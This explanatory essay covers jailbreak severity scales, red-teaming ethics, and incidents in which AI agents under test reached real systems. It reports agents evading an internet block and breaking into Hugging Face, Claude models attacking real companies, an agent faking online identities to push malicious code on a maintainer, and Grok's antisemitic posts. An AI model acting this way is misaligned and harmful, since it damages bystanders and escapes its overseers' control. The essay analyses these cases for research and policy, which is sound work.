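According to Anthropic's statement that day, quoted in Willison (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the government's security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note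 from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It reports that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest.

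Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these over-blocked requests a "safety margin" and places the Amazon technique within it. A jailbreak within the margin gets the model to do something its filters should have stopped, but the result is routine defensive work. More serious jailbreaks give access to a specific harmful ability or, if they are universal, a whole class of them.

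Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the suspension.

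The technology site Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor and called the American response outsized, though it admitted that it knew very little about the specifics. The public argument that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities relies on tests by Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The company does not describe how it prompted the weaker models, and a flaw is easier to find when the tester already knows where it is. Even if weaker models can find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, the jailbreak technique might have found harder ones, although Anthropic says that it exposed no ability unique to its strongest models.

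The government lifted the controls after the new classifier was in place, so its decision doesn't show whether officials considered the bypass harmless or considered it dangerous but were satisfied with the repair. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested both the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If the company is right about the weaker models, the suspension did more harm than the jailbreak, because every customer lost access and many later had more of their harmless requests refused.

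### Two scales for severity

Security specialists have long rated ordinary software flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jailbreaks had no comparable scale, and Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies dispute the severity of what outside researchers report. Anthropic proposed a scale for jailbreaks in the Fable 5 announcement, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* tells security practitioners that this was the part of the announcement that deserved their attention.

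Anthropic published an early draft in July 2026 under the name Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score four things and add up the results:

- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
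- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow technique exposes one very dangerous flaw in widely used software, or if a fix is not likely soon.

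Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in common software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would rate as severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By this logic, the Amazon technique would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. Otherwise, reviewers would have to move on to the other criteria.

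The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three. The first two in the table give a severity rating, and the other two give a likelihood rating. The two ratings combine into a grade from low to critical.

| Criterion | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
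|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Close to what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

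Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final grade. A zero means that ordinary company policies and security ratings should deal with the problem. The Forum stresses that it does not mean the jailbreak is harmless. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework until then. Tom's Hardware finds the two schemes strikingly similar and notes that Anthropic helped found the Forum, but could not confirm that the company was involved in the new one.

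Suppose a specialist finds a jailbreak that gets a leading model to both find software flaws and write malware, almost as well as it could without safeguards. Under the Forum's method, it would score three for capability gain and three for scope. Both likelihood scores are zero, because the jailbreak took a large budget to find and takes constant expert steering to use. A few months later, someone posts a simplified version that beginners can use, and the likelihood scores rise to three. Two years later, a model with the same abilities is free to download, and the capability gain score falls to zero.

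The last step follows from the moving baseline and can mislead. The jailbreak matters less once the ability is widely available, but by then the public may be in greater danger than when the score was at its highest. A falling score means only that fixing this jailbreak has become less urgent for the developer.

Both scales cover only attacks on computer systems, so they would not cover the fraudster's email, racist abuse or fake sexual images. Anthropic also leaves fraud that involves no hacking outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers. Techzine objected in July that Anthropic was writing rules for its whole industry and that OpenAI was missing from the list of partners. OpenAI belongs to the Forum, which partly answers the second objection. The first is still partly valid, because the companies that wrote the Forum's scale also sell the models it will be used to judge.

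### Do most jailbreaks matter?

Sceptics can draw on much of this evidence. The novices in the laboratory gained little from models without filters, the beginners on crime forums seem to have gained little too, and the best-known jailbreak of 2026 may have revealed nothing that a cheaper model couldn't. Techzine recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misinformation, which now seems almost absurd because anyone who wants to produce misinformation can run a far better model at home with its safeguards removed. Even Anthropic expects that the vast majority of jailbreaks will not release dangerous behaviour.

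The more capable a model is, the more harm a successful jailbreak can do. A jailbreak of GPT-2 could produce only clumsy prose. A jailbreak of a model that outperforms most human experts at breaking into computers could give the user that skill, and if the model has tools, it may carry out the attack itself. The early alarm about GPT-2 was premature, but that is not evidence that later alarms will be, because other models gained the feared ability within a few years.

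Both views can be right about the same set of jailbreaks. If 999 out of 1,000 jailbreaks did $100 worth of harm each and one did $10 million, nearly all would be trivial, as the sceptics say, but the one exception would account for 99 percent of the damage. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common where a few events are much larger than the rest. It makes a long record of harmless jailbreaks only weak evidence about the next one.

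The worst cases are harder to undo when anyone can download the model. Homeland Security News Wire warns that people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, and that the developer cannot correct copies already in use. Anthropic could train a new classifier for Fable 5 within weeks and switch the model off in the meantime, but neither remedy would be available for a model already on thousands of private computers.

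Someone who provokes a model out of curiosity will find it hard to judge uplift from the reply alone. A frightening answer may be wrong or repeat what is in any textbook, and software flaws that nobody knew about may appear in a dull-looking list. Anthropic, Amazon and the US government had the reported replies, other models for comparison and expert staff, and they still took more than two weeks to assess a single technique.

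## When is it acceptable to provoke harmful behaviour as a test?

A developer cannot fix a flaw until someone finds it. Anthropic could train a classifier against the Amazon researchers' technique only because the researchers had first made Claude Fable 5 do something it was supposed to refuse. A criminal who found the same technique would have had good reason to keep it secret. If nobody looks for such flaws before release, users will find them afterwards, and some people will get hurt.

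Looking for flaws can justify provoking harmful behaviour if the test is contained and someone can use the result. Car makers have to crash cars to learn how they fail, but they do it in a closed hall with dummies in the seats. Pasting a well-known jailbreak into a chatbot and getting the expected answer reveals nothing new. Finding a flaw in an open-weight model doesn't fix the copies already in use, but it may persuade the developer to hold back the next version.

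### What research ethics would require

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computer research. It adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out American principles for research on human subjects. The Menlo Report keeps Belmont's principles of respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice, and adds respect for law and the public interest.

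Respect for persons normally means asking for consent, but the Menlo Report points out that computing research often affects people who are not its subjects. For instance, a researcher who studies a network of hijacked computers works on machines whose owners may never hear of the study. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh likely benefits against likely harms, reduce the harms, and plan how to respond if something goes wrong. Justice concerns who bears the risks and who gains from the results. Respect for law and the public interest includes openness about methods, so that outsiders can hold researchers to account.

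Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model will help a poisoner. Asking for a complete recipe is necessary only if a less dangerous test would not answer the question. If the model readily gives the early, harmless steps, the tester may already know enough. Proportion also limits how far the test should go. Once a reply has clearly begun to give real instructions, the tester has proof that the safeguard failed, and the remaining steps may add danger without adding evidence. An expert who has to judge whether the instructions would work may still need to see all of them, in which case the tester should restrict who sees the full reply.

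Containment means keeping the model's replies and actions away from people who could use them or be hurt by them. Replies can go in a restricted store, for example, but not in the team's general chat channel. Consent is needed from everyone the test exposes to harm, including a colleague who has to read 300 of the replies.

### Does the doctrine of double effect help?

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of self-defence, concerns acts that have both a good and a bad effect. In its usual modern form, it permits such an act if the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad. It allows a doctor to give a dying patient a painkiller that could shorten her life, because the relief comes from the drug and not from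 her death, but it doesn't allow the doctor to kill her to end her pain.

A tester appears to break the rule against using harm as a means to a good end, because the tester works for hours to get a harmful reply and has no finding without it.

But this confuses the harmful output with the harm it could cause. Instructions for making a poison hurt nobody while they stay in a locked file. The tester intends the text to exist and be read by a few people, much as a locksmith hired to test a door intends to open it without intending a burglary. On this reading, harms such as a leak are side effects, and the doctrine allows the test if they are small enough compared with what the tester expects to learn.

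Sometimes producing the output is itself harmful. An agent that attacks a live computer does damage before anyone reads its log, and a sexual image of a real child wrongs that child as soon as someone makes it. The doctrine explains why the grounds that allow a tester to collect dangerous text don't allow them to collect even one such image.

The doctrine of double effect is less useful when a tester did not foresee the harm, because it was designed for people who know what their act may cause. The question then is whether a careful tester would have foreseen it. The philosopher Michael Walzer made a related argument about war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that soldiers must do more than not intend to kill civilians. They must also try to reduce the danger to civilians, even at some risk to themselves. Similarly, a tester might have to accept a slower or less realistic test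 to reduce the danger to others.

### Three tests that reached real systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that a test of hacking ability had reached outsiders. In each case an agent had to solve a security challenge, typically by breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden piece of data. Each organisation ran its models without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. This is reasonable because a test with the filters on measures the filters rather than the model's ability, and developers also need to know what a model could do for someone who had got past them.

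OpenAI's agents were meant to work without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways around the block and shared what they learned on an improvised, unauthorised message board. Some then searched other organisations' systems for answers to the test. From 10 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers, and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. They had also got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service.

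The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The test ran without the system prompts, classifiers and automated reviews that restrain OpenAI's commercial products, and without the programs that monitor models' written reasoning. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In later tests with ChatGPT's ordinary setup, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

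OpenAI's staff had some warning. In late May, a team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what this meant, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI also commissioned an outside analysis from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore did not cover why nobody acted in May and June, which is the most important question for judging the company's care.

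After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them led to unauthorised access at three organisations. The test instructions told the model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

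In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after identifying the system as real in its reasoning. The earliest incident happened in April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed anything.

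AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one security challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

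| Tester | Internet access | Protections missing | People who had not consented |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but the agents got around the block | Product safeguards and monitoring of the models' reasoning | Hugging Face and its users, and a Modal customer |
| Anthropic | On by mistake | Classifiers and the usual monitoring for misuse | Three organisations, and owners of systems that ran the malicious software |
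| AISI | On by choice | The developers' cyber classifiers, and live monitoring of the test | The maintainer and other people the agent contacted |

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 percent) contained unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would take such actions. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a faulty instruction also implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution.

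### What the testers owed to outsiders

Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in a test, and the software maintainer did not know they were in one. The testers could hardly have asked for consent, because they did not know whom the agents would reach. When testers cannot identify the people at risk, they should contain the test so that it cannot reach anyone.

AISI's case is the hardest to defend as necessary. The institute gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it to approach people. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could probably have allowed the downloads without opening the rest of the internet. AISI accepts that it was too slow to revisit a decision that had seemed reasonable with weaker models. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

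Anthropic's mistake was more ordinary. Checking the connections before the test would have found the fault, and a truthful prompt might have changed what the model did. The company had reason to remove the classifiers, but it acknowledges that doing so is safe only with proper containment, which makes the check more important than it would be for an ordinary product.

OpenAI did try to isolate its test, but it is more questionable whether the test was proportionate. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Very hard tasks are useful because a test that every current model passes cannot show whether the next one is more capable. But an agent that keeps working on a problem it cannot solve will try increasingly strange methods. OpenAI now wants its models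 to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and AISI has added checks that its tasks can be solved in the intended way.

Defenders of these tests can point out that they found the sort of behaviour AISI says it exists to uncover, and that it is better for a government institute to see an agent deceive a stranger than for a criminal to see it first. The discovery was valuable, but it depended on people who had not agreed to help. One maintainer read the code carefully, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had missed the malicious code, the same test would have put it into public software.

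The Menlo principle of justice also applies here. Large developers and governments gain knowledge from such tests, while the risk may fall on a volunteer who maintains a free software project. People who bear a risk for someone else's research should at least hear about it afterwards. Anthropic informed the three organisations involved in its incidents on 27 July, three days after identifying them. AISI worked with the software platform GitHub to notify users whom the agent had approached. Both steps gave people a chance to protect themselves, though neither amounts to consent.

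### The people who do the testing

Testers usually know what the work involves, but not always how it will make them feel. Valen Tagliabue, who tests models by breaking their safeguards, told The Guardian in April 2026 that success thrilled him, but that long sessions spent manipulating something that answers like a person also left him distressed.

Provoking harmful responses burdens red teamers in two ways. They are exposed to the output, as are content moderators, the people who review violent or abusive posts for social media companies. Unlike moderators, they also have to imagine what a stalker or a terrorist would ask, write it convincingly, and keep going when the model refuses. Pendse and colleagues, in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), call this second burden interactional labour and argue that red teamers' unmet mental health needs are a matter of workplace safety. They look for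 remedies in other jobs with similar demands, including acting, therapy and conflict photography. Actors who play murderers, for example, have routines for stepping out of the role after a performance, but few red teamers have anything similar.

Earlier evidence was more positive. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 paid workers make nearly 39,000 attacks on language models. When surveyed, participants mostly said they enjoyed the work and reported little negative emotion. This may be partly because the organisers had warned them about the content and told them to avoid subjects they could not tolerate. People who found the work upsetting could also have left early or never started. Paid workers who send a few dozen attacks to a weak model also do different work from a specialist who spends months trying to get detailed descriptions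 of child abuse or mass murder.

Consent given on the first day is not enough, because a tester may discover in the third week that a topic is unbearable. Consent is voluntary only if testers can change topics without losing pay or standing. Employers can also limit hours, share out the worst material and offer counselling. They can use other models to write attacks and sort the replies, but someone still has to read a sample to check the sorting.

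Many testers, such as the hobbyists who trade jailbreaks online, have no employer, and nobody checks on them after a distressing session. A company that offers the public prizes for attacking its models gets some of the benefit of a workforce without the usual duties to it. It could reasonably give these testers at least the clear warning and the freedom to avoid certain subjects that Ganguli's workers got.

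### Could the model itself be wronged?

Some philosophers think that chatbots probably have no feelings to hurt, as most people who provoke them assume, but that the chance they do is too large to ignore. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, as a dog's do and a hammer's do not. These philosophers argue that if there is a realistic chance that a model has moral status, people should give its possible interests some weight. Repeated threats or abuse might harm those interests, so on this view a person who plans to subject a model to them needs a reason, and should go no further than the reason requires.

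*Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), by the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims, examines whether this concern conflicts with the work of keeping AI under control. Safety researchers confine models, watch them, deceive them about their situation and alter them through training. Doing these things to a human being would raise serious ethical questions. Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between AI safety and AI welfare. They recommend looking for measures that serve both aims and preparing ways to decide cases where no such measure exists, but they do not conclude that safety work should stop.

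Telling a model the truth about a test can protect bystanders, whether or not it benefits the model. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude was falsely told that it had no internet access, which contributed to attacks on three real organisations. However, a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test, so the tester learns less.

In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer chat service. The company presented this as a precaution for the model's possible welfare and said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status. In pre-release tests, Claude had shown what the company called a pattern of apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and had tended to end such conversations when it could. Claude is meant to end a chat when a user asks it to, or as a last resort when a user remains abusive after attempts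 to redirect them have failed. Anthropic told Claude not to end a chat when someone might be about to harm themselves or others. Users can start a new chat immediately after Claude ends one.

The best argument for the feature is that it barely inconveniences users. It also hinders testing only slightly, since a red teamer who loses one conversation can start another. If the feature does protect something, it does so only within a single chat, and a determined user can start many more.

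Critics object that models cannot be harmed. Models learn from human writing in which people who are insulted or threatened say that they are upset, so a model that produces the same words may only be continuing the pattern. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, which would make any talk of fear or pain part of the role. Further training also shapes what a model writes about itself, so a developer can make expressions of distress more or less common without anyone knowing whether the model's experience, if any, has changed. Complaints made during a jailbreak are especially poor evidence of distress, because a jailbreak is designed to make a model write things it otherwise would not.

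This is a strong objection to treating a model's words as testimony. It does not prove that no model could have experiences, because a model could produce the same words with or without them. The remaining dispute is about how much weight a small possibility deserves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is one chance in 1,000 that models can suffer at all, and that if they can, each attack hurts as much as a rude remark hurts a person. The expected harm from the contest in which people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents would then equal that of 1,800 rude remarks. But all the attacks share a single risk, so very probably none of them hurt anything, and there is one chance in 1,000 that all 1.8 million did.

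Some people think such a calculation gives too much weight to remote possibilities. Even those who accept it should compare the result with the harm a test can prevent. A universal jailbreak for a model that can attack hospitals threatens people, who certainly can suffer. The argument from moral status is therefore a weak reason to cancel a serious test, though it is a better reason to stop an abusive script once the tester has the answer.

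Provoking a model might also affect how the user treats other people, whether or not the model feels anything. Immanuel Kant held that people have no direct duties to animals, but that someone who treats them cruelly becomes hard in his dealings with other people. Kate Darling, a researcher on robots and society, has applied the same reasoning to robots that people treat as if they were alive. A chatbot that begs a user to stop sounds more like a person than any animal does, so ignoring it might make the user less responsive to pleas from other people.

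Whether this work makes testers callous is an empirical question, and the long dispute over violent video games suggests that the answer will not be simple. People can distinguish play from life. Purpose probably matters too, since a tester who dislikes writing threats but does it to find a flaw is practising something different from someone who enjoys making a model plead. A tester who is still upset by the work has evidently not become callous. The risk may be greater for one who has stopped being upset, which is another reason for employers to rotate the work.

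### When the output is itself a crime

Some output, such as AI-generated sexual images of children in the UK, is illegal for anyone to create, including software companies. A developer that tested whether its image generator could produce these images would have risked committing the offence it hoped to prevent. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in November 2025 that companies were either legally blocked from such testing or faced significant legal risk. Developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked.

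The law rests on more than one idea of harm. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes how offences designed to punish the abuse behind a photograph now cover pictures for which nobody abused a child, and asks whether there can be a crime without a victim. British law has treated realistic artificial images like photographs since 1994. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), defends this by citing the effects on real children. Offenders often use the faces of children they know or of earlier victims, and use the images to groom or blackmail. The volume of artificial material can also make it harder to identify children in real danger. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, identified 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, based on the percentage increase in the factsheet.

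If a test produces a picture of an identifiable child, it wrongs that child whatever the tester intended, and the child cannot consent. The strict form of the doctrine of double effect would forbid the test, because the wrong is the means to the finding. A picture that resembles no real person is a harder case. As with the poison instructions, its harm comes from what may happen if it spreads, and strict containment can reduce that risk. Someone who thinks making such an image is wrong in itself will not accept this reasoning.

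The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, allows for a narrow exception. The Secretary of State can make regulations creating a defence for people the government has authorised to test whether someone has made or adapted a system to produce prohibited material, or whether a system could produce it. The defence can cover offences involving child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. It can also cover possession of advice on abusing children, so testers could check text models as well as image generators.

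Under the Act's commencement provisions, this part came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act passed. It gave the minister a power to set up the scheme but did not by itself authorise any company to start testing. A tester has a defence only after the minister has made regulations, Parliament has approved them, and the government has authorised that tester under them. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government promised rigorous oversight and strict mandatory safeguards. The regulations may attach conditions to each authorisation, allow the minister to suspend or withdraw it, and make a breach of the conditions a criminal offence.

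The Internet Watch Foundation welcomed the measure in the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Its support matters because its analysts view these images as part of their job and would have good reason to oppose a scheme that carelessly produced more of them.

The conditions from research ethics suggest what the regulations should contain. Necessity would require a developer to first exhaust the tests that produce no image, such as searching the training data for known abuse material and checking whether the model refuses a request before generating an image. Authorised testing could then show what happens when someone defeats the refusal, which these tests do not reveal. Proportion would mean making only as many images as are needed to answer the question, never with the likeness of a real child. Containment would mean controlling how the images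 are stored and deleting them promptly. The testers would need more protection than other red teamers, since this material is the most likely to harm them.

Authorisation can also determine whether a test is lawful. A specialist with a licence, a sealed computer and a duty to report can lawfully do what a volunteer at home cannot, even if both want to protect children. A volunteer who generates a child abuse image to prove that a company's filter is broken commits an offence, and may commit a second by sending the company the image as evidence.

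## Should developers sell models that are meant to be unpredictable?

Some companies sell access to chatbots designed to swear, insult and shock. Such replies are a milder form of the harmful ones that testers provoke and try to keep from the public.

Some customers who ask for an unpredictable model want variety. A novelist who requests ten opening lines wants ten different ones, and a player wants the innkeeper in a game to say something new on each visit. A model can provide that variety with all its safeguards in place. Other customers want replies that most models refuse to give. A developer satisfies them by loosening the model's limits, which may not make its replies any more varied.

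### Does more randomness make a model more creative?

The simplest way to get variety is to raise the temperature, which evens out the probabilities of possible next tokens, but this works only up to a point. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) defines novelty as a combination of quality and originality, with originality measured against the model's training data. As the temperature rose, the small open model OLMo-7B at first became more novel because it repeated less memorised text, then less novel because the writing got worse. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in chemistry. A small Llama model explored more designs at moderate temperatures, but at 1.25 and 1.5 it produced fewer valid molecules and met the researchers' requirements less often.

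In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and Kaushal (2026) measured how token probabilities change when text becomes incoherent. They gave another small Llama model 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. At 1.5, the number of tokens sharing 95 percent of the probability grew from about one to about 131, and around 13 percentage points of probability moved to tokens that were implausible before the temperature adjustment. The same measurements showed no clear difference between 0.3 and 0.8.

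A simplified example shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose one sensible token has a score of 15 and 10,000 unsuitable ones have a score of 0. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the chance of drawing an unsuitable token from 0.3 percent to 31 percent. Each unsuitable token is still very unlikely, but there are so many that their small probabilities add up.

Even moderate increases in temperature don't improve everything people mean by creativity. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no visible relationship between temperature and "convergent creativity", which is roughly how well an idea fits the task. Peeperkorn and colleagues reported in 2024 that temperature did not correlate significantly with a text's cohesion. Developers can also get variety with less loss of accuracy. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) presents a sampling method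 that limits how widely probability can spread among the candidate tokens, and reports up to 25.6 percent higher accuracy than established methods.

*Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) found that creativity and hallucination, the invention of false details, tend to rise together, and that larger models showed more of both. Invention is useful to a novelist but dangerous in medical answers. None of these experiments required removing safeguards, so a developer that only wants to offer variety has little reason to loosen them. Broadwater's repeated tests found somewhat more safety failures at higher temperatures, an unwanted side effect that developers would need to control.

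### Grok's "unhinged" mode

In early 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave paying users of its chatbot Grok 3 a choice of voice personalities. TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point* describes one called "unhinged", which yells at and insults users and sometimes screams before ending the conversation. Techzine lists others, including a storyteller, a conspiracy theorist, an unauthorised therapist, a pretend doctor and a "sexy" voice marked 18+. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition* contrasts these with the more restricted products of xAI's competitors.

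Despite its name, the unhinged voice is fairly predictable. Someone who selects it expects abuse and gets it, and only the wording is surprising. 404 Media later found that Grok's website was exposing the instructions behind many of its characters. xAI had scripted their extreme behaviour, and had instructed one character, a conspiracist, to convince users that a secret group controls the world.

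An insult comedian is a fair comparison for the unhinged voice, because people buy tickets knowing what they will hear. The comparison fits the conspiracist less well. An audience can enjoy insults without believing them, but a character designed to persuade succeeds only if someone believes what it says.

The comparison also assumes that users are adults. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, an assessment by a nonprofit that reviews media for families, describes tests with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. The website did not ask for an age, and the app accepted any birth date. Users who said they were under 18 could talk to only one companion, the mildest character, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, it began to answer in the voices of adult characters and with explicit sexual content, without anyone selecting another mode. The testers were looking for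 failures, so their results don't show how often a teenager would encounter one.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok's most notorious failure happened outside the unhinged mode. Its account on X, Musk's social network, replies to users in public, and the people who read those replies have not chosen a personality for it. On 8 July 2025, the account published antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of these posts were unprompted.

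Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and announced on 4 July that xAI had improved it significantly. According to PolitiFact, xAI changed Grok's public system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each user's message, over that holiday weekend. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate.

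xAI's explanation pointed to a different text. The company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had mistakenly added an old set of instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Staff then ran experiments to find out which lines had caused the trouble. They blamed an instruction to be blunt without fear of offending people, another to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering, and a third to reply like an engaging human. When a thread already contained hate speech, these lines led Grok to match it.

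In its first public response, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. Later that week it apologised and said it had deleted the old instructions, reworked the system, rerun the threads that had triggered the replies, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It also promised to publish the new system prompt. But Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts. Outsiders therefore could not have predicted the problem from what xAI had published, and they must rely on xAI's account of the cause.

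Musk offered a shorter explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This fits part of the company's explanation, because some users did bait the chatbot, but it leaves out who had instructed Grok to adopt other people's tone. A chatbot that copies the tone of posts on a large social network will sooner or later copy hateful ones, and xAI could have foreseen this without knowing which posts Grok would copy.

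The company also had earlier warnings. In February, users discovered that someone had altered Grok's instructions so that it would not name Musk as a source of misinformation. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt both times. After two failures caused by a few lines of text, ordinary care required testing every later change to those lines, including accidental ones. xAI says it normally tests Grok's instructions before release, so the July update somehow bypassed that procedure.

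Some effects of the episode outlasted the faulty instructions. In mid-July, xAI said that its new model, Grok 4, had no surname and searched the internet when users asked for one, which led it to the "MechaHitler" meme. The company added an instruction, quoted by Willison, that responses must come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of earlier versions. It did not abandon the looser style. According to The Decoder, xAI removed the permission for politically incorrect statements from Grok 3 after the posts, but Grok 4's instructions allowed them if well supported.

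### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to loosen its limits more cautiously. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. PurePC's Polish report *Nowa polityka OpenAI. ChatGPT będzie mógł generować treści erotyczne* (2025) reproduces a post in which he conceded that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made the chatbot less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems.

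OpenAI began by estimating users' ages from how they used their accounts. The Independent's *ChatGPT will now predict your age* reports that adults the system misjudged could prove their age with an identity document or a selfie. Adult mode would still have banned non-consensual content, deepfakes and illegal acts. *ChatGPT dla dorosłych ze szczegółami. Część osób będzie zawiedziona* (2026), from the Polish site Telepolis, reports that OpenAI had narrowed the launch to text, without images, video or voice.

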